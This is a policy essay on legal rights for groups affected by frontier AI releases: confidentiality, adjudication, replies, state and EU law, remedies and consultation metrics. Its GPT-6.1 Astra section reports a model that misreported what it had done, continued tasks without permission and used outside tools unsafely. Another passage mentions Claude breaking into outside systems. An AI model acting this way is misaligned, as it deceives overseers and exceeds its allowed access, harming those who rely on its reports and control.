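The release date of a flagship model can affect a company's share price. Google, Meta and Microsoft are already publicly traded. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading toward public listings too, with private valuations close to $1 trillion each.

Securities law allows a company to share inside information with a representative body. In the United States, the rule against selective disclosure to investors makes an exception for people who agree to keep the information confidential. But members would have to stop trading the securities of the developer, its main suppliers and its big shareholders while they held inside information. The ban should also cover prediction markets, where people bet on AI releases.

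A Danish case shows that a conscientious representative can easily get into trouble for sharing information. An employee-elected director of a financial company told the head of his trade union about a planned merger. The union leader then told colleagues, one of whom bought shares. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that a representative may pass on such information only if doing so is closely linked to his duties and strictly necessary for them.

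A company could raise antitrust problems by sharing its plans privately with a few competitors, though Belfield sees none in telling the public or a government. A body that learns OpenAI's release date and then meets Anthropic could pass the date on by accident. It should therefore keep a separate set of papers for each company, and preferably a separate small panel of members.

### What members can tell their groups

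A representative who can't tell her group anything will gradually stop representing it. If she represents translators, for example, she can't ask them what they think of a release she isn't allowed to mention, and when the model comes out they will want to know why she kept quiet. But if representatives aren't bound to secrecy, the company may tell them less, as apparently happened to DeepMind Health's reviewers, who worked without secrecy agreements.

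Letting members ask general questions is part of the answer. A member who knows that a model will be retired in June can still ask its users how much notice they would need if any model they relied on were withdrawn. Someone may guess the reason, especially if she asks with unusual urgency, so it helps to ask such questions routinely, before there is anything to hide.

Confidentiality should also end automatically once the company announces a decision. Members could then publish their opinion and explain what they knew, except for anything the company had listed as needing longer protection. They should be free at all times to say that a consultation is under way and whether the company has refused them documents. An exception might be necessary for a security test, where the existence of the consultation must be kept secret.

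### Who rules on a refusal

In Transluce's pilot, disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted findings. This is a decent procedure for a six-week pilot that both sides want, but every step lies within OpenAI's own organisation.

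A legal right requires someone outside the company to rule on secrecy claims, as a German conciliation committee does in disputes about trade secrets. A regulator could appoint an adjudicator with security clearance to read the disputed document and decide which level of secrecy applies. The company would have to say what harm disclosure would do, to whom, and until when, and could not simply call the document "commercially sensitive".

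The adjudicator should have about five working days to decide, or two for a hacking test. Meanwhile, the document should go only to the cleared expert, because disclosure can't be undone once 20 members have read it. The notice period should also pause. Otherwise a company could refuse everything on the first day and wait for the period to expire, whereas under this rule a weak refusal would delay the company's own release. Security fixes and other steps that protect people should never have to wait for the dispute to be resolved.

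### What counts as a reply

Suppose a developer plans to retire a model in 90 days, and a body representing people with disabilities who depend on it asks for 180. The developer replies that it values the feedback and will take it into account as it plans the transition, but doesn't say whether it will grant the extra time.

A better reply would say that the company will keep the model running for 120 days but can't manage 180 because it has promised the computers to another service from June. It would also say that the company will publish by March 1 a guide to moving to the new model, and name the manager responsible for it. The users may still be disappointed, but they would know what they got and could ask whether other computers would do.

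An adequate reply should therefore meet five conditions:

1. It arrives while the company can still change the plan.
2. It answers each recommendation separately, saying whether the company accepts it, accepts part of it or rejects it.
3. For each rejection, it gives the real reason and the main fact behind it.
4. For each acceptance, it says what will change, by when, and who is responsible.
5. Someone with the power to make the decision signs it.

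If the company gives a reason that rests on secret evidence, the cleared expert can review the evidence and tell members whether it supports the reason. The body should publish its opinion and the company's reply side by side as soon as confidentiality allows.

Companies could fairly object that a body might send 200 recommendations to slow them down. The law could let companies group similar recommendations and require individual answers only to the ten the body ranks highest.

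The adjudicator would judge only whether a reply is complete, not whether it is wise. If she could reject a reply because she disagreed with the decision, the consultation right would become a veto held by one official. A company could therefore satisfy all five conditions and still do exactly what it planned. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point about evaluators, whose work may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A reply at least shows how much weight the company gave the affected group's views.

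### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help, but more deceptive than the previous model because it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

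The table shows what a representative body would have learned if it had held the rights in the schedule since the start of the year.

| Date | What happened | What the body would have received |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI says it can't rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra | Notice of an exceptional release, and the start of a three-week consultation |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run | Updated notice by September 1 |
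| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Nothing new, since it already has the company's reply |
| Not public | GPT-6.1 Astra does badly in internal tests | A summary of the results, if the model had passed the checks for use by staff; the full results for its expert |
| 14 days before the planned release | OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-6.1 Astra | Release notice with the updated test summary |
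| September 28 | The Wall Street Journal reports the cancellation | Notice within two working days of OpenAI's decision |

In some ways the scheme does poorly. The body would have heard about the restarted run on September 1, the same day OpenAI announced it publicly in *Path to Astra*. That run may have produced GPT-6.1, though OpenAI's account mentions only "future versions of Astra". The release notice would have arrived before the newspaper report only if OpenAI had been aiming for October 11 or earlier. Notice of the cancellation would have been certain to come first only if OpenAI had decided by September 23.

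The internal-use notice might have come much sooner, but a model that fails its checks and never reaches the staff would not trigger it. The simplest way to fix this defect in the schedule is to require the same summary whether the model passes or fails.

The body would not have improved the decision either. OpenAI's researchers found the problem, and the company acted on it without outsiders telling it to, though doing so put it at some disadvantage. The body might even have made the decision harder, since some members could have represented users who wanted a more capable assistant and would tolerate its occasional lies about what it had done.

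The scheme would have mattered much more if OpenAI's managers had wanted to release the new model. Members would have learned from the release notice that it was more deceptive than the old one. They could have asked the company why it was going ahead, and the cleared expert could have checked how large the difference was. Without the scheme, outsiders would have had to rely on employees to speak up or on the company to describe the regression candidly when it published its test results.

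But the members could have insisted on an answer only if the release counted as exceptional. GPT-6.1 was not the first model in its line to reach the critical threshold, and no standing rule required a new model to be at least as honest as the last. The list of exceptional releases therefore needs a fourth entry, for a model that does worse than its predecessor on an important safety test.

After the cancellation, a body could also have asked whether staff were still using GPT-6.1, and with what restrictions. The question would have been useful because Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, is quoted by Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, as saying that development has to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships a model to users. OpenAI also expects its next models to be more capable, so the members might have asked whether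 those will have to pass the same tests.

An evaluator working under Transluce's current terms could have investigated all of this but would not have been allowed to publish the results. Transluce's agreement forbids it to publish findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a model that OpenAI cancels before release remains internal.

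## Giving the rights legal force and checking that they are honoured

Transluce has access to OpenAI under a six-week agreement, and OpenAI does not have to offer another. A developer that voluntarily adopted a schedule of notices and replies could drop it just as easily. The rights will last only if someone outside the company can enforce them and the company cannot repeal them on its own.

### Four ways to bind a developer

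A developer can promise to consult, write the duty into its charter (the document that sets out how a company is governed), or accept it in a contract. A legislature can also impose the duty by statute.

| Route | Who can enforce it | Who can repeal it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Usually nobody | The developer, at any time |
| Charter | Directors, shareholders, and any trust or council the charter empowers | Shareholders, by whatever majority the charter requires |
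| Contract | The parties, and outsiders only if the contract gives them rights | The parties together, or either one by not renewing |
| Statute | A regulator, an attorney general or the affected group, depending on the text | The legislature |

A developer can give a promise some legal force by adding it to a framework that the law requires it to follow. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that breaks its framework faces a fine. Suppose Anthropic added a promise to warn the maintainers of public code repositories before every hacking test. Breaking that promise would then arguably break the law. Anthropic could delete the promise at any time, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.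 Only the state's attorney general could sue, not the maintainers. Still, this approach needs no new legislation, and a developer that is serious about consultation has little reason to refuse it. Translators would gain less from it, since the framework concerns catastrophic risks.

Contracts suit a group with something to offer, such as residents whose support a data centre needs. A government can also use its buying power, as Frazier's council would, and stop paying a developer that doesn't consult. But the next administration can drop that condition, and people who didn't sign a contract usually can't enforce it. A contract can also weaken a statute. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a federal agency that wanted to keep a test secret might be able to override a state duty to disclose it.

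Statutes are the hardest of the four to repeal, but legislatures can weaken them. New York's RAISE Act originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027, so the fines fell by 90% before any could be imposed. However, the change was made in public, and voters can remove the officials responsible.

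### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known attempt to bind a frontier developer through its own structure. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of the company's filing to go public, the trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors and may not directly hold its stock. The board oversees the managers, but the trustees do not approve training runs or releases themselves.

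As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees also had a small information right, because the company had to notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter its business. These would presumably include a merger but not a hacking test.

The trust's power has no end date, but Fortune notes that the trust can be amended. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong. That is a fair reason, but the rule also lets stockholders remove a restraint on their own interests if enough of them agree.

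Affected groups have no part in choosing the trustees or enforcing the trust agreement. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees elect their successors. Under the 2023 terms, only the company and groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough could enforce the agreement. Translators, for example, can't nominate, question or replace a trustee, however much she may care about them. Her job is to look after the company's public mission, which covers everybody, so she would have to weigh translators' interests against those of patients who want cheap translation.

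The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* calls the trust a promising early step, but one not yet proven to withstand shareholder pressure. It notes that pressure from investors led Etsy to abandon its move towards becoming a public-benefit corporation. It suggests a stakeholder council made up of a rotating group of experts and ordinary people, which could hold a board seat or work under a contract with the company.

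*Shared Code* also describes the "golden share", which lets an outside organisation block specific violations of a company's mission. This could be the most useful idea for affected groups if the share's powers were kept narrow. A representative body could hold a share whose only power was to veto changes to the body's own rights. The body would have no say in running the company, but shareholders could not abolish consultation without its consent. Getting a company to issue such a share would be difficult. *Shared Code* notes that investors are wary of unusual structures and that companies find it hard to change course once powerful stakeholders are established. At Anthropic, the co-founders would probably have to agree, since Fortune reports that a single share held through their company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the board.

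### What California and New York require

The two state laws are very similar. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law is in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

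A developer must publish a report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new model. The report must give the release date and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. A developer can therefore comply without telling affected groups about a model before its release. The report must also give people a way to contact the developer, but the developer does not have to reply.

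Regulators get more information than the public does. In California, large developers must normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours. Both states exempt these documents from their public records laws, and the public gets only an annual report with anonymised totals.

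The definition of an incident is also narrow. A catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nobody is known to have been hurt when Claude broke into outside systems, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Unless a model had deceived Anthropic to get around its controls, the break-ins probably fell outside the definition. If so, Anthropic did not have to report them to the state, let alone to the maintainers of PyPI.

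SB 53 gives a right to a reply, but only to employees. A worker responsible for safety risks can report a danger anonymously inside the company, and a large developer must then send her monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. If the company retaliates and she shows reasonable cause, a court can grant her a temporary order that stays in force during an appeal. She can also recover her legal fees if she wins. A legislature that wanted to protect outsiders could copy much of this wording.

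The law reserves seats for labour and public-interest groups, but on the wrong body. The seats are on a consortium for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, where six of the 14 members come from unions and groups such as consumer advocates. They serve without pay, the consortium dissolves once it reports, and the provision depends on the legislature funding it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a funding rule worth copying. Large developers share the cost of the office that supervises them, and may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share. The same levy could fund representative bodies, and no single company could threaten to stop paying.

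### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving an affected group rights of its own. Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI systems at work, but it gives the workers and representatives no right to a reply.

An amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for some systems, including those used in employment (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). Workers will have to wait until December 2, 2027, for those rules to apply, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Act as a whole takes full effect only in 2028 (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025)).

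The Act separately requires frontier developers to publish a summary of their training data and to give the European Commission technical documents on request. Neither duty involves consulting affected groups.

The EU's due-diligence directive requires very large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and supply chains, and to consult the workers and communities directly affected. Early in 2026, the EU narrowed the directive to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. The amendment also removed an EU-wide rule that would have let victims sue. The directive applies from July 2029.

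Data workers would benefit most from the directive, since they are part of a developer's supply chain even when a contractor employs them. Translators would gain hardly anything, because the directive does not cover what customers do with a product.

### Bills in Washington and a report in Westminster

Congress has three leading proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of them yet law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies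 and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to third parties.

Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, spent more than a year on similar questions. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. The committee wants an AI Bill, a single independent regulator, and duties of care at every stage from design to use. High-risk systems would need approval in advance (UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)).

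One of its recommendations mentions groups directly. It would require disclosure of the use of any system that significantly affects individuals, groups or communities, and a "full and comprehensible explanation" of the system's purpose, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). This would help someone whom an algorithm had rejected for a job, but it would come too late for anyone who wanted to influence the underlying model.

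The government had two months to respond. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

Approval before release is the most promising idea in both capitals for affected groups, because it would give frontier models the permit stage that the Aarhus Convention's hearings depend on. Approval doesn't guarantee a hearing, so a legislature would still have to require one.

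| Law or proposal | Owed to the public | Owed to regulators | Owed to affected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework; report by the day of release | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing specific |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Technical documents | Notice to workers, from their employer, from December 2027 |
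| EU due-diligence directive, from July 2029 | Annual statement | Cooperation with investigations | Engagement, mainly for people in the supply chain |
| UK committee's proposal | Transparency at every stage | Requests to approve high-risk systems | An explanation when a system is in use |

The most useful information in the table goes to regulators in confidence. A modest amendment to the state laws would require the regulator to pass the relevant part to a recognised representative body, under the same secrecy rules. New York's office may share its reports with other parts of government, but the law does not provide for sharing them with PyPI's maintainers.

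### Remedies and what they cost

An adjudicator's order to disclose is the least burdensome remedy. Both sides lose a few days and pay some lawyers' fees, and there is some risk of a leak. The order only works if it comes early, because proof that a network was isolated is no use to the maintainers after the test.

Fines are easy to administer, but small ones are easy to ignore, such as Germany's maximum of €10,000 for keeping a works council uninformed. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Suppose a new model would earn a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion an extra $20 million a day, and proper consultation would delay the release by three weeks. The developer would gain $420 million by skipping the consultation, so a fine would deter it only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay, exceeded $420 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the developer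 even if it were certain to pay. Under the EU's AI Act, the usual maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, which in this case would be $1.5 billion. That fine would deter the developer if it saw more than a 28% chance of paying.

The numbers are invented, and a company also cares about its reputation, but they suggest that a flat fine works only for duties that cost the company little, such as sending a notice on time. Large fines have drawbacks too, because companies fight them for years and the money normally goes to the state, not to the group the company failed to consult.

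If a company must pause until it has consulted, it gains nothing by trying to skip the consultation, much as a German employer gains nothing from a dismissal that the law treats as void. But a pause can harm other people. Patients in small clinics wait three more weeks for a model that works in their language, and customers who have planned around the release date lose money. A group might also threaten to seek a pause in order to win concessions unrelated to the harm it faces.

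A pause should last no longer than the skipped consultation would have taken, apply only to the decision in dispute, and never delay a security fix. It also has to come before the decision takes effect, because withdrawing a model that millions of people already use creates a new group of affected people, and a developer cannot recall a model it has published for anyone to download.

A court or regulator would review the disputes that remain. It would check whether the company gave notice, supplied the documents and answered the objections, and could send the decision back if the company hadn't. A court is independent but slow, and a case that takes a year will outlast the model. A regulator is faster and can look at secret evidence, but it may be short of staff or too friendly with the companies it supervises.

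Both state laws leave it to the attorney general to bring cases, and New York's expressly rules out private lawsuits. This protects developers from many weak claims, but leaves an affected group with no remedy if the attorney general is too busy to act. A reasonable middle course is to let only recognised representative bodies sue, and only over whether the procedure was followed. Courts could award them their legal costs when they win, as SB 53 allows for whistleblowers.

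### What companies do when they consult voluntarily

How much legal pressure is needed depends on what companies do without it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) provides the best recent evidence. The researchers analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International, to find out why each recommended involving outsiders. They then surveyed 130 people who build AI systems commercially and interviewed ten of them.

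The aims in the guidance differed from those in practice. Of the 29 organisations, 26 wanted participation to give affected people more power over decisions, but only 11% of the practitioners gave that as a reason for involving anyone. Their more common reasons were to understand what stakeholders needed (58%) and to make the product easier to use (48%).

The same gap appeared in whom practitioners involved. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. For people who were affected but weren't users, the figures were 32% and 11%. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it than those who didn't. Many left out groups they expected to affect, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the gap.

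Timing was also a problem, because the most common methods, prototype and usability testing, happen after a company has decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives together with the people who would use it or be affected by it. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

These results don't describe frontier developers specifically. Most of the respondents came from Prolific, a survey recruitment website, and they worked on many kinds of AI. Interviewees had volunteered, so they probably cared more about participation than their colleagues, which makes the findings reflect slightly worse on industry. The percentages also represent small numbers of people, as 4% of 130 is about five.

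Only 28% of practitioners said they involved people to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked it as their second most important reason. Legal duties therefore seem to get attention where they exist, which is relevant to the choice between a promise and a statute.

### The ECNL framework

Companies that want to do better can already find detailed advice. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside, a British consultancy, developed theirs with more than 300 people and groups. ECNL and SocietyInside's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) asks for three things:

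- a shared purpose, which goes beyond the interests of the company running the exercise
- a trustworthy process, which is inclusive, open and fair, and honest about what the company won't change
- visible impact, meaning that the exercise contributes significantly to a decision, and that the company explains why it rejected any advice

The framework includes practical questions that a legislature might not think of, such as whether the briefing materials are biased, whether the company pays civil society groups as well as individuals, and whether the people who hear the advice work with the engineers who could act on it. Lindsey Andersen of BSR, an organisation that advises companies on social responsibility, says in the framework that participants often hear nothing back because the staff who ran the consultation were never part of the product team.

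In 2023 and 2024, ECNL tested the framework with Discord, a messaging platform, on the models that detect abuse and harassment, especially involving teenagers. ECNL spoke directly with Discord's engineers as well as its policy staff, which led to franker conversations about technical limits. At the end, Discord committed to using the feedback in its products and reporting the changes. ECNL says the pilot was never an audit, and it does not name any product that had changed.

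Amsterdam's city government tried the framework on "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces. A panel of residents recommended lights and recognisable stickers so that people could tell what the bikes were, and the city added them.

The framework is good guidance for a company that wants to listen. It advises the organiser to find a champion on the board and win over influential sceptics. This advice is realistic, but it shows how much depends on goodwill, since participants have nobody to complain to if the champion leaves.

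### A checklist for judging a scheme

An outsider can judge a consultation scheme from a few documents and dates, and can ask the same questions of a statutory body as of a company's own panel.

| Question | What to ask for | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did notice come before the decision? | The date of the notice, and of the first contract, booking or announcement | Members hear about a release after customers do |
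| Did the documents arrive? | A list of what members requested, received and were refused | The company decides alone what is secret |
| Did the company reply? | Each recommendation beside its answer | One letter thanks everybody |
| Did any decision change? | The plan before and after consultation | Only the wording or the launch event changed |
| Are the members independent? | Who appoints, pays and can remove them | The company can close the body |
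| Can they afford to do the work? | The budget, and who controls it | Members must ask the company for an expert |

DeepMind Health's panel would get a mixed result. It had a budget, saw unredacted contracts and received a point-by-point reply in 2017. But it would fail on notice, because the move to Google surprised its members, and on independence, because the company could close it.

Funding is the easiest problem to solve. A body of 20 members, each working the 197 hours a year estimated earlier for covering both Anthropic and OpenAI, would cost $197,000 a year at $50 an hour. Adding $300,000 for a cleared expert and $300,000 for a small staff brings the total to about $800,000 a year, or 0.0016% of $50 billion in revenue. Himmelreich is right that participation uses up resources, but at this scale the scarce resource is people's time.

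### Why a count of changed decisions can mislead

Outsiders can learn more from how many decisions changed after consultation than from how many meetings were held, but a simple count gives trivial changes the same weight as important ones. One developer might consult on 20 decisions and change 12, scoring 60%, when each change only reworded a notice or moved a date by a few days. Another might consult on 20 and change two, scoring 10%, even though one of those changes disconnected a hacking test from the internet.

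The practices that Kallina and colleagues found would produce this kind of error. A company that consults late, when only small changes are possible, can accept most of what it hears. Amsterdam's stickers count as a changed decision, and a useful one, but they don't show whether residents could have persuaded the city not to use the bikes at all.

Companies can also inflate the count of changes. A manager who knows that changes are being counted can add an unpopular feature to the draft and then remove it, or the company can credit the body with a change it had already planned. Conversely, a scheme that works very well could record no changes if developers drop their worst plans before consultation. The count also includes bad changes, such as translators delaying a model that patients needed.

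It would be better to study a few decisions closely. Each year, a reviewer whom the company didn't choose could pick ten at random, including some that the company called routine. For each, she would compare dated drafts from before and after the consultation, read the objections, and ask the engineers what they had already planned to do. She would also ask the affected group, before it saw the outcome, which change mattered most to it. Developers would have to keep their drafts. SB 53 already imposes a similar duty by requiring them to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years.
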